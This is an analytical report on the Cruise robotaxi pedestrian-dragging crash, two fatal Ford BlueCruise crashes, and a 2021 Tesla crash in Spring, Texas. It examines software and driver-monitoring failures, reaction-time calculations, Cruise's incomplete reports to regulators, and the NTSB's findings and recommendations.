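| Second collision | 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her | The Nissan's impact, then the robotaxi's late braking |
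| Stop | 1.78 seconds after | The robotaxi halted for about a twentieth of a second | The software's emergency braking |
| Dragging | 1.83 to 8.8 seconds after | The robotaxi drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her beneath it | The software's decision to pull over |

The police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault" and cited both the driver and the woman for traffic violations. These findings explain the first collision well and the second reasonably well, but not the dragging, because the robotaxi had already stopped and nothing the Nissan's driver had done required it to move again.

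### Why the software drove on

The robotaxi had tracked the woman for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, and did not account for the possibility that one might knock the other into it.

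Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the software began to lose track of the pedestrian, and it eventually braked for an unidentified object in the road ahead. According to Exponent, the failure to identify her did not affect what happened next, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a person.

The software's mistake about the woman's position did matter, because it led the software to record a side impact instead of a frontal one. It used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out which part of the car had hit something. The woman was by then so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car.

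A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software rated a side impact as less severe and responded by pulling over to the edge of the road. This was meant to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. A car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard, and Cruise's cars had already drawn complaints for blocking streets and emergency crews. However, pulling over is safer than stopping in the lane only if nobody is under the car.

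The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane and the software rejected the spot. One camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

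The car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact, which Exponent called the "root cause" of the dragging, was the last error before the car moved. An earlier cause was Cruise's decision to let a car move by itself after hitting something it presumed to be a person. Cruise had *remote assistance*, staff at a distance who respond to a driverless vehicle's requests for guidance without steering it. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Making the car wait for them would have blocked a lane for a short time. It would not have been a perfect safeguard, since remote staff can also give wrong answers, as they did in Austin in 2026.

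Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Not every driver is that responsible, and the Nissan's driver did drive on. Still, this is the clearest point in the review where the robotaxi did worse than a careful person would have.

### Could a careful driver have avoided hitting her?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the accident would never have happened "but for a human hit-and-run driver". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who co-proposed the duty of care for computer drivers, calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete. He argues that other people will always create dangers and that a robotaxi has to respond to them reasonably. If the woman had seen the Nissan coming, for instance, she might have run back into the robotaxi's lane.

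Koopman objects first to the robotaxi's speed. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect them. Koopman thinks the robotaxi may have broken this rule. The prediction was correct, which gives Cruise a defence, but accelerating left less time to react to anything unexpected.

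He claims only that "at least some" human drivers would have braked or swerved, and cites Exponent, which had said the same. But Exponent also concluded that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the collision. Glare or the car's windscreen pillar might have hidden the Nissan's impact, and few people would expect a pedestrian to land in front of them from the next lane.

Exponent's own figures allow a test. It calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped short of her if it had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact. Subtracting 0.78 seconds from the time of each earlier event gives the time available to react:

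| Event | Time before contact | Time left to start braking | Typical human reaction time, per Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nissan hits her | 2.9 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 2.0 to 3.0 seconds |
| She separates from the Nissan | 1.17 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 2.0 to 3.0 seconds |
| She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 0.78 seconds | None | 1.1 to 1.6 seconds |

A driver who saw the Nissan hit her and reacted in 2.0 seconds would have just stopped in time, if the brakes responded as quickly to a foot as to the computer. Most drivers in Exponent's range would not have stopped in time. Exponent reached its more pessimistic answer by adding 1.1 to 1.2 seconds of braking to the reaction time and comparing the total with the 2.9 seconds to contact. That comparison understates the margin, as the NTSB's similar method did for Tempe.

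A careful driver might also have been going more slowly. In Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, an essay about other companies' crashes, the test is whether a "careful and competent human driver" would have expected a raised risk and changed behaviour beforehand. Here the warning sign was a pedestrian stranded in the next lane. The robotaxi was travelling at about 15 mph, or 22 feet per second, when she stopped there, and it continued to accelerate. If a driver had held that speed instead, the logged speeds suggest that the car would have been about 80 feet from the point of contact when the Nissan hit her. Braking at about 0.7 g takes 11 feet from 15 mph, so:

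time to react = (80 − 11)/22 ≈ 3.1 seconds

Allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond leaves about 2.9 seconds, which covers nearly all of Exponent's range. This rough estimate supports Koopman's view that a careful driver could have avoided her, but it doesn't show that an average driver would have.

Koopman makes the firmer claim that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian entirely by responding as soon as she landed in its lane. This is true only if the software needed no time to recognise her, because she landed at the last possible moment for braking. His criticism of the car for not responding to the collision beside it is better supported. The car commanded the brakes about 2.65 seconds after the Nissan hit her, no faster than the human drivers in Exponent's range. Exponent wrote that the robotaxi's collision with her "may not have been avoidable" even if the software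 had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.1 seconds its own figures allow for a reaction. Exponent did list the software's failure to anticipate her entering the lane as a contributing factor.

Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its human supervisors too early, and that one in the car could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash supports the second claim. Even Uber's distracted operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact, and a supervisor in San Francisco would have had 1.8 seconds before the car moved again. The Tempe crash gives less support to his suggestion that a supervisor would arguably have stopped the car before it hit the woman, because that depends on the supervisor paying attention.

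### How the blame moved to the other driver

The first reporters to cover the crash blamed the robotaxi. San Francisco's fire department had announced that rescuers found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, without mentioning the Nissan. Cruise had video of the Nissan hitting her, and its managers set out to correct the story. At 1:22 a.m. the head of government affairs proposed showing regulators a short clip first, to "establish clear fault of human driver".

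Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's managers knew about the dragging at that stage. An engineer reported it to colleagues at 3:45 a.m., and senior managers discussed it at 6:45 and decided to leave their public statement unchanged. Cruise kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", and kept showing them a video that ended at the impact. Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, after a local politician told its reporter about it.

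Cruise used the Nissan's driver much like a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, to draw attention away from its own system. The driver was not actually one, because that person controlled the car that hit the woman first and deserved blame for hitting her and fleeing. The robotaxi had no operator, so investigators had no phone to search and no cabin video of someone looking away. The human nearest to the system's failure was in another car and had no part in the dragging. Three weeks later, when Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, tried to talk California's regulator out of suspending the company, he still described the crash as a "human led accident".

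### What Cruise left out

Cruise met several public bodies on October 3. It planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let "the video speak for itself", and answer questions. Notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA describe the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly". But the engineer presenting the video from home had a poor internet connection. The NHTSA officials did not see all of the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

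An hour later Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled that the full video played, with glitches. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped, and a check of the engineer's computer did not establish which account was correct. That afternoon, the video played properly for city police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the car move again and asked about it.

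At the time, NHTSA's standing order required companies to report a crash within a day and describe what happened before, during and after it. Cruise had assigned the report to a paralegal, who left out the dragging and said he did not know about it. His ten-day report also omitted it. Cruise first included the dragging in a report on November 3, after GM pressed it to.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing the incomplete report, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do. However, employees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not asked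 about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel replied that this relief does not prove anyone had planned to mislead the DMV. That is fair, but anyone who was relieved knew that the DMV had missed something important and could have told it.

A paralegal and an engineer with a bad internet connection were closest to these failures, but Quinn Emanuel put the main responsibility on the senior lawyers and government-affairs staff who should have presented the facts. Koopman adds that Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had both approved the one-day report.

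The omission also affected safety. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Robotaxis with the same flaw therefore stayed on the road for another three weeks, while the DMV lacked a clear account of what one of them had done.

### Penalties for the report, not the crash

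On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the DMV wrote that the pullover had increased the risk of further injury and that Cruise's omission put "the safety of the public at risk". Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles, for which it had written software that would have kept the car still.

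The later penalties concerned disclosure. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly on its mileage, software changes and traffic violations for at least two years. NHTSA said it discovered the omission by watching the video. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined the company $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

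In November 2024, Cruise admitted a federal criminal charge of submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

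These prosecutors had a simpler case than those who considered charging Uber in Tempe, because a federal order specifically required Cruise to report the crash, and its dated report had an obvious omission. They did not need to prove who had designed the pullover maneuver or that the design was negligent. The penalties are therefore little evidence of who was responsible for the woman's injuries. She received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

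Vogt resigned and Cruise dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's nearly 4,000 employees. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business.

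### Reviews that the company paid for

Unlike the companies in an NTSB investigation, Cruise and GM chose who would write the analysis. They jointly hired Quinn Emanuel, and Cruise hired Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), a law-school research centre, described Exponent as "known for working with defendants" and complained about the heavy redactions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data were complete. Quinn Emanuel interviewed none of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them.

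Even so, both firms published findings that hurt their client. Exponent documented the false side impact, the faulty map and the legs in the camera's view. Quinn Emanuel published embarrassing internal messages, and prosecutors later gave Cruise credit for making the investigation public. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, yet he based his critique almost entirely on the facts in them.

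Their judgments are less dependable than their facts. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later Cruise admitted to a charge that included intent to influence an investigation. A company may accept a charge in a settlement to avoid a trial, so the admission is not equivalent to a jury's finding, but it casts doubt on the law firm's more lenient conclusion.

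The limits on what the reviewers examined matter more. Exponent excluded Cruise's safety systems and culture from its review, although the NTSB had examined Uber's. Quinn Emanuel excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations. Neither firm investigated how Cruise had come to approve a car that would move after hitting a person, or who had judged it ready to run without a supervisor.

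## San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024: Ford's hands-free system

BlueCruise, Ford's partial driving automation, had the kinds of safeguards the NTSB had wanted from Tesla. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and drivers can take their hands off the wheel only on limited-access highways Ford has approved. Even so, in early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-E SUVs using BlueCruise hit stationary cars eight days apart, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

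### Twelve seconds of clear road in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the speed limit. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane ahead of him. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the Texas legal limit. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped there, but thought alcohol might explain it.

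The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly and missed the Honda. She did not recall seeing any lights on it, and Newsday (2026) reported that she said they were not working. But police video shows the Honda's hazard lights flashing after the crash, and a stretched filament in one bulb indicates that a brake or parking light was on at impact.

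The Ford driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He looked at the screen for 4 of the last 5 seconds before impact, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, followed by glances at the road of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The car had chimed 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact to make him look up. Each chime meant that he had looked away continuously for five to eight seconds. Adding these periods to the final 4 seconds, the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

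An attentive driver could have stopped. As in the Tempe calculations, the stopping distance is the distance covered while the driver reacts plus the braking distance. The NTSB cites a simulator study in which drivers who had glanced away only briefly took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. The agency also assumes that a car like this can brake at 1 g, or 32.2 feet per second squared. At 74.7 mph (109.6 feet per second), the total is about 351 feet, so the driver could have noticed the Honda as late as 3.2 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. People react more slowly to something unexpected at night, but he had far more time than this, since he was about 880 feet away even at the second chime.

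The driver told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all", and later told Ford that he had been paying attention to the road. The NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The evidence is circumstantial, since drivers also look at maps in ordinary cars, but it is fairly good. He looked away from the road for half of the last 30 seconds before the crash, which would have been hard to do while steering and staying in the lane. He had also driven the car nearly 12,000 miles and understood how the system worked.

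Intoxication and phone use are harder to exclude. Police saw no sign that the driver was intoxicated, but they relied on a roadside check because Texas does not automatically require a blood test after a fatal crash. The driver also had a second phone number through a Google-owned service, and Google had not given investigators its records despite several subpoenas.

### Drink, a phone and roadworks in Philadelphia

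At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a Toyota Prius was standing in the left lane of Interstate 95 with a Hyundai Elantra behind it. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the Prius's driver, whose car had stalled, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) and the NTSB's report. Newsday, however, repeated an account in which the two cars had already collided. One man was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it when a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, killing both men. The speed limit in the roadworks was 45 mph.

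FOX 29's *Dimple Patel, woman accused of driving drunk in hands-free mode, killing 2* reported that police described the Elantra as pulled over on a narrow left shoulder but mostly in the lane. That shoulder was 4.5 feet wide, and there was no right shoulder. The NTSB ruled out the highway as a factor because the lanes were open and the signs were in place. That conclusion seems hasty, since the layout left a broken-down car nowhere safe to stop.

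The Ford's driver, Dimple Patel, 23, told police that she had been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 g/dL of alcohol in her serum, the liquid part of the blood. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided by 1.2 and then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 g/dL per hour:

0.126/1.2 + 3.5 × (0.01 to 0.025) ≈ 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL

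Pennsylvania presumes impairment at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08. A later blood test also found THC, but nobody had recorded when the sample was taken, and frequent users can have that much THC in their blood long after the effects have worn off. The NTSB therefore wrote only that cannabis "may have" worsened the driver's impairment.

The evidence that she was using a phone comes mainly from one picture, taken by the car's camera two seconds before impact. It shows her facing forward with her forearms apparently on the steering wheel and a dark, rectangular object in her left hand. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they would not show her using an app. The police could not download the phone's data, and the NTSB never obtained the phone.

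It is less certain than in San Antonio that an attentive driver could have stopped. With no traffic in the way, the Elantra would have been visible around the curve from at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at 71 mph. But another car, a Hyundai Genesis, was ahead of the Ford in the same lane. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars and lost control. By two seconds before impact the Genesis had moved over, and the Ford was 209 feet from the Elantra, but the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis had stopped blocking the view. With the same reaction time and braking as in the San Antonio calculation, the stopping distances are:

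| Speed | Distance needed to stop | From 209 feet away |
|---|---|---|
| 71 mph | 325 feet | Hits the Elantra at about 59 mph |
| 45 mph | 167 feet | Stops 42 feet short |

If the Genesis hid the Elantra until the last three seconds or so before impact, even a sober driver watching the road could not have stopped from 71 mph. The NTSB concluded that Patel had "adequate opportunity" to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it, but its analysis supports this most clearly for a driver at the speed limit. Her speed may therefore have mattered as much as her inattention. The Genesis's swerve was also a warning that might have led a sober, attentive driver to start slowing sooner.

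The finding of overreliance is weaker here too. The car's data show that the driver had been in hands-free mode for only 86 seconds. The car also recorded her eyes off the road at 77 mph shortly before she switched BlueCruise on, although she may have been looking at the controls. The NTSB based its finding on an alert 26 seconds before impact and on the way she apparently held the phone to avoid another alert. It did not know how often she had used the system, yet it wrote elsewhere in its report that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor.

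### What the camera counted as attention

Ford's driver-monitoring camera sits on top of the steering column. Its software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. The system treats the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look back at the windscreen, the alerts become more urgent, and the car eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops.

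A 0.2-second glance at the windscreen restarts the five-second clock. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road were each long enough to restart it, but too short for him to recognise a stopped car. The software rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, throughout the final five seconds. Each of his glances at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single glance. Ford's software did not add the glances together, so it did not detect inattention that was apparent only from the total.

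In Philadelphia the camera misread what Patel was looking at, rating her attentive with high confidence for the full five seconds. In November 2024 investigators had a man sit in a parked Mach-E, match Patel's posture in the photograph and look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The software classified him as looking at the windscreen whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera could not see an object held above the wheel, and someone looking at one faces roughly the same way as someone watching the road. The test involved only one man, three inches taller than Patel, and it shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she did.

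The camera also does not monitor for drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford's separate feature for detecting a lack of alertness measures how unsteadily the driver steers, so it cannot work while BlueCruise is steering.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, sets stricter conditions for its top safety ratings:

| | Ford's system in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
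| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted when they total 10 seconds in 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Under these rules, the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would not have reset the count. It is uncertain whether another warning would have saved the Honda's driver, because two chimes in half a minute had not kept the Ford driver's eyes on the road. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, cited research in which drivers learned the sequence of such warnings and did other things between them. She said she uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids its lane-centering because "I will get distracted".

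### Why neither car braked

Two systems could have slowed the Fords. The first, adaptive cruise control, keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford programmed it to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, and it counts a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving. Both Fords were above that speed, so their cruise control would not have slowed for the stopped cars even if it had detected them.

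The reason is false alarms. Radar measures the speed of a moving object well, but a stopped car can look much like a sign, an overpass or a bridge support. A fast car also has to identify the object from farther away, which makes mistakes more likely. Braking hard at 70 mph for an overpass could cause a crash behind the car. Ford told the NTSB that it balanced these risks in a way "consistent with the industry".

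The second system, automatic emergency braking, works at any speed above 3 mph, but it needs the radar and camera together to be highly confident of a hazard. Ford's software scores that confidence from 0 to 5 and brakes only at 5. The Philadelphia car recorded what the sensors made of the scene:

| Seconds before impact | What the sensors reported |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis |
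| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 | A stationary vehicle 26 feet ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Software requests a collision warning |

The camera never identified a threat, although a picture it took one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet away and the shape of a person beside it. The detection at 0.4 seconds probably came from the radar alone. The warning, if it sounded, came too late to help.

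The equivalent module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing. Ford suggested that it had lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash. Data from another module show that emergency braking was switched on but never triggered.

Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were probably beyond the system's abilities. This counters the claim that the two cars malfunctioned, but it is a poor defence of the wider design, because Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, knowing that above 65 mph the car would probably not stop for a broken-down vehicle. The owner's manual mentioned weaker detection of unlit vehicles at night, but did not state that cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

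A federal standard that takes effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must come on but need not reduce the impact by any set amount. The NTSB estimated that if the San Antonio car had started braking where a car travelling at 62 mph would need to brake to avoid a collision, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. According to one study of rear-end collisions, that would have reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. The NTSB called this benefit speculative because the standard does not require a faster car to brake that early.

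### What drivers could switch off, and how fast they could go

A driver could turn off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, although the setting returned to "on" the next time the car started. The NTSB objected to this option because it removes a layer of safety redundancy when the driver is likely to be less attentive. Neither driver had turned emergency braking off, so the option played no part in either crash.

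Ford offered Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed limits from signs and a map and adjusts the car's speed to them. Drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to run up to 20 mph over the limit. At that maximum setting, it would have allowed the car's actual speed in San Antonio and 65 mph in the Philadelphia roadworks. A crash at 65 mph has about 80 percent of the energy of one at 72 mph. Requiring the feature would therefore have helped little unless Ford had also reduced the 20 mph margin, as the NTSB acknowledged.

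The NTSB inferred that Patel had not turned the feature on, because it allowed at most 20 mph over the limit and 72 mph exceeds the posted 45 by more than that. This assumes the camera had read the temporary signs. Ford's map still gave the limit as 55, so if the car had relied on the map, the feature would have permitted 75 mph. The car did not record which limit it was using or whether the feature was on. Roadworks switched off hands-free driving only if they closed or narrowed the lanes enough to break BlueCruise's other rules. Drivers with their hands on the wheel could set BlueCruise to 113 mph.

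### Two statements that begin with the driver

The Board's statements of cause for the two crashes were:

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Driver's failure to respond, due to distraction, likely by the navigation system, stemming from overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving | Driver's failure to respond, due to alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, likely by a phone, stemming from overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise |
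| First contributing factor | The car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle | Driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone |
| Second contributing factor | The position of the Honda, which may have stopped there because its driver was impaired | Ford's inadequate integration of speed management with BlueCruise, which permitted excessive speed |

The Board's method has not changed much. It began with the person at the wheel, as it had for Tempe, and attributed the inattention to overreliance, as it had in the Autopilot cases. If anything, it gave the wider system less weight than before. It had named weak monitoring as a contributing factor at Mountain View and NHTSA's inaction as one at Delray Beach. It named neither as a contributing factor in the Ford crashes, although its findings severely criticise both.

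The two statements are also inconsistent with each other. Neither car responded to a stationary vehicle in time, but the Board listed that failure only for San Antonio. It may have reasoned that in Philadelphia the driver's speed made the failure more likely, because it found that the car's warnings and brakes would probably have worked better at 45 mph.

The NTSB (2026) headed its news release with the finding that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. The release does not mention that the Philadelphia driver was drunk, the first reason given in the Board's own statement. Someone who read only the release would probably blame the technology more than the Board did.

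### Does it matter that the driver was drunk?

A drunk driver going 72 mph through roadworks at 3 a.m. is dangerous in any car, so the Philadelphia crash on its own is weak evidence against BlueCruise. The San Antonio crash is much stronger evidence because the driver, who was in the same model of car and showed no sign of drinking, also failed to respond to a stationary vehicle while the camera rated him attentive. The faults in the monitoring and braking therefore do not depend on the driver being drunk.

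The NTSB concluded that driver-assistance technology cannot make up for impairment, that impaired people often cannot judge whether they are fit to drive, and that the car therefore has to intervene. It repeated a 2022 recommendation that all new vehicles have technology to detect drunk drivers and limit or prevent their driving. About 12,400 people died in crashes involving a drunk driver in 2023. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to require such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline and still had not set a date for a rule.

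This reasoning is sound as far as prevention goes, but it does not reduce Patel's responsibility. It also means that her drinking strengthens the systemic finding about the lack of impairment detection and weakens the one about overreliance.

Ford and other carmakers stress that these systems do not replace the driver, who must be ready to take over at any time. That is correct, and it is a good reason to hold both drivers responsible. Ford also says that BlueCruise monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, which is hard to accept after these crashes. Missy Cummings, the engineer who had testified against Tesla over the Key Largo crash, told Newsday that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably "take their minds off the driving task" too.

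### The case against the Philadelphia driver

Patel turned herself in to police in September 2024. She faces charges including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence and involuntary manslaughter, according to ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E*. The state police said nobody should ever leave such technology alone to do the driving. The case was still pending in late March 2026, with no trial date.

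The police and the NTSB agree on the Philadelphia driver's speed, drinking and use of BlueCruise, but differ on how certain they are about the phone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Woman who used hands-free driving system in fatal DUI crash on I-95* (2024) reported that authorities said she was holding her phone, while the NTSB wrote that the object resembled a phone and that phone use was "likely". Likely phone use is enough to support a safety recommendation, but a jury would need to be more certain to convict her on that basis.

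Her lawyer said that Pennsylvania law requires a court to find that her intoxication caused the crash, according to the Associated Press' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E* (2024). The NTSB did not need to separate the effects of alcohol, the phone, speed and automation, and called them "potentially interacting factors". Prosecutors have to isolate the effect of alcohol at least enough to show that drinking made a difference. The defence could argue that the Genesis blocked her view and that her Mustang failed to brake. But a harm can have several legal causes, and her speed and phone use would hardly help her, since she was responsible for both.

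The timing of the alcohol tests may also matter. Pennsylvania's presumption of impairment applies to alcohol measured within two hours of driving, and the hospital took its sample well after that. The NTSB could use the result to estimate Patel's alcohol level at the time of the crash, but a defence lawyer can question each assumption in the estimate. Ford's speed controls, which the Board listed as a contributing factor, are not obviously relevant to a trial about whether Patel was drunk and whether that caused two men's deaths.

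### What the Board asked for

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its driver posted about it on an owners' forum. It heard about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB, which had heard about it from a state trooper asking for help with BlueCruise. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but not whether the airbags had gone off. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

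These delays weaken NHTSA's crash database. By December 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports on partial automation, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford had filed 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically. More than half of new cars from nine other large makers can steer and control their speed at the same time, so the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

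The NTSB also criticised the lack of federal standards. The United States has no performance rules for driver monitoring and no guidelines for partial automation, whereas the European Union requires distraction warnings and crash recorders that cover driver-assistance systems. NHTSA had planned to consider a similar recording rule but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB doubted that partial automation makes driving safer. It cited a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only collision warnings and automatic braking.

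The NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations on April 14 and asked for replies within 90 days:

| Recipient | Recommendation | Status in the NTSB's report |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the system can do (H-26-1) | None given |
| NHTSA | Require cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes (H-26-2) | None given |
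| NHTSA | Require crash recorders to store data on partial automation (H-26-3) | Unacceptable response |
| NHTSA | Require monitoring that adds up short glances and recognises phones in the line of sight (H-26-4) | Awaiting response |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new vehicles (H-26-5) | None given |
| Ford | In new vehicles, keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and limit speeding (H-26-6) | None given |

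The Board was able to call NHTSA's response to H-26-3 unacceptable, even though the recommendation was new, because it replaced three recommendations from 2017 that NHTSA and the Department of Transportation had never carried out.

NHTSA opened its own defect investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. A recall could cover Mach-Es already on the road, while the NTSB's two recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles and Ford is free to decline them.

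## Spring and Katy, Texas: when the first reports blamed the automation

Data from the cars showed that the automation was on in both Ford crashes, but similar data weakened the case against the automation after two Tesla crashes in suburbs of Houston. Early reports of the 2021 crash in Spring described a Tesla with nobody at the wheel. After the 2026 crash in Katy, the driver told police that his car had been driving itself. Elish expected the nearest human to be blamed in the first days after an accident. In these crashes people suspected the technology first, though two cases are too few to show how often that happens.

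### The empty seat in Spring

At about 9:07 p.m. on April 17, 2021, a Model S ran off a residential road, hit a tree and burned. Its 59-year-old owner and a 69-year-old passenger died. The driver's seat was empty, and the owner's body was in the left rear seat. According to The Dallas Express, a Harris County constable told a newspaper that there had been "no one at the wheel" but added that the investigation was not complete. Many people inferred that the men had let Autopilot drive.

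The NTSB's investigators had better evidence than where a body was found after a fire. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, the owner's home security camera filmed him getting into the driver's seat, and the car travelled only about 550 feet before leaving the road. NTSB (2021) attributed the bent steering wheel to an impact.

The fire had destroyed the storage device in the central console. The airbag control module was damaged but survived, and its manufacturer helped the NTSB's laboratory repair and read it. According to *Tesla crash texas driver seat occupied ntsb* (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2021), the data show that both front seats were occupied, both belts were buckled and the accelerator was pressed as far as 98.8 percent.

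The Board concluded that the driver had moved to the back seat after the crash, as Krisher reported in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (2023). The autopsy fits this explanation. Smoke inhalation contributed to his death, so he was still breathing after the fire began.

Investigators also took a similar car to the site. Autosteer, which Autopilot requires, would not switch on there because the road had no lane lines. Cruise control worked, but only up to the 30 mph limit, and the crashed car had reached 67 mph. The NTSB also reviewed usage data and found "no use of the Autopilot system at any time" while this owner had the car, according to Shepardson and Jin. Such data would normally come from Tesla, but the site test supports the same conclusion without the company's records.

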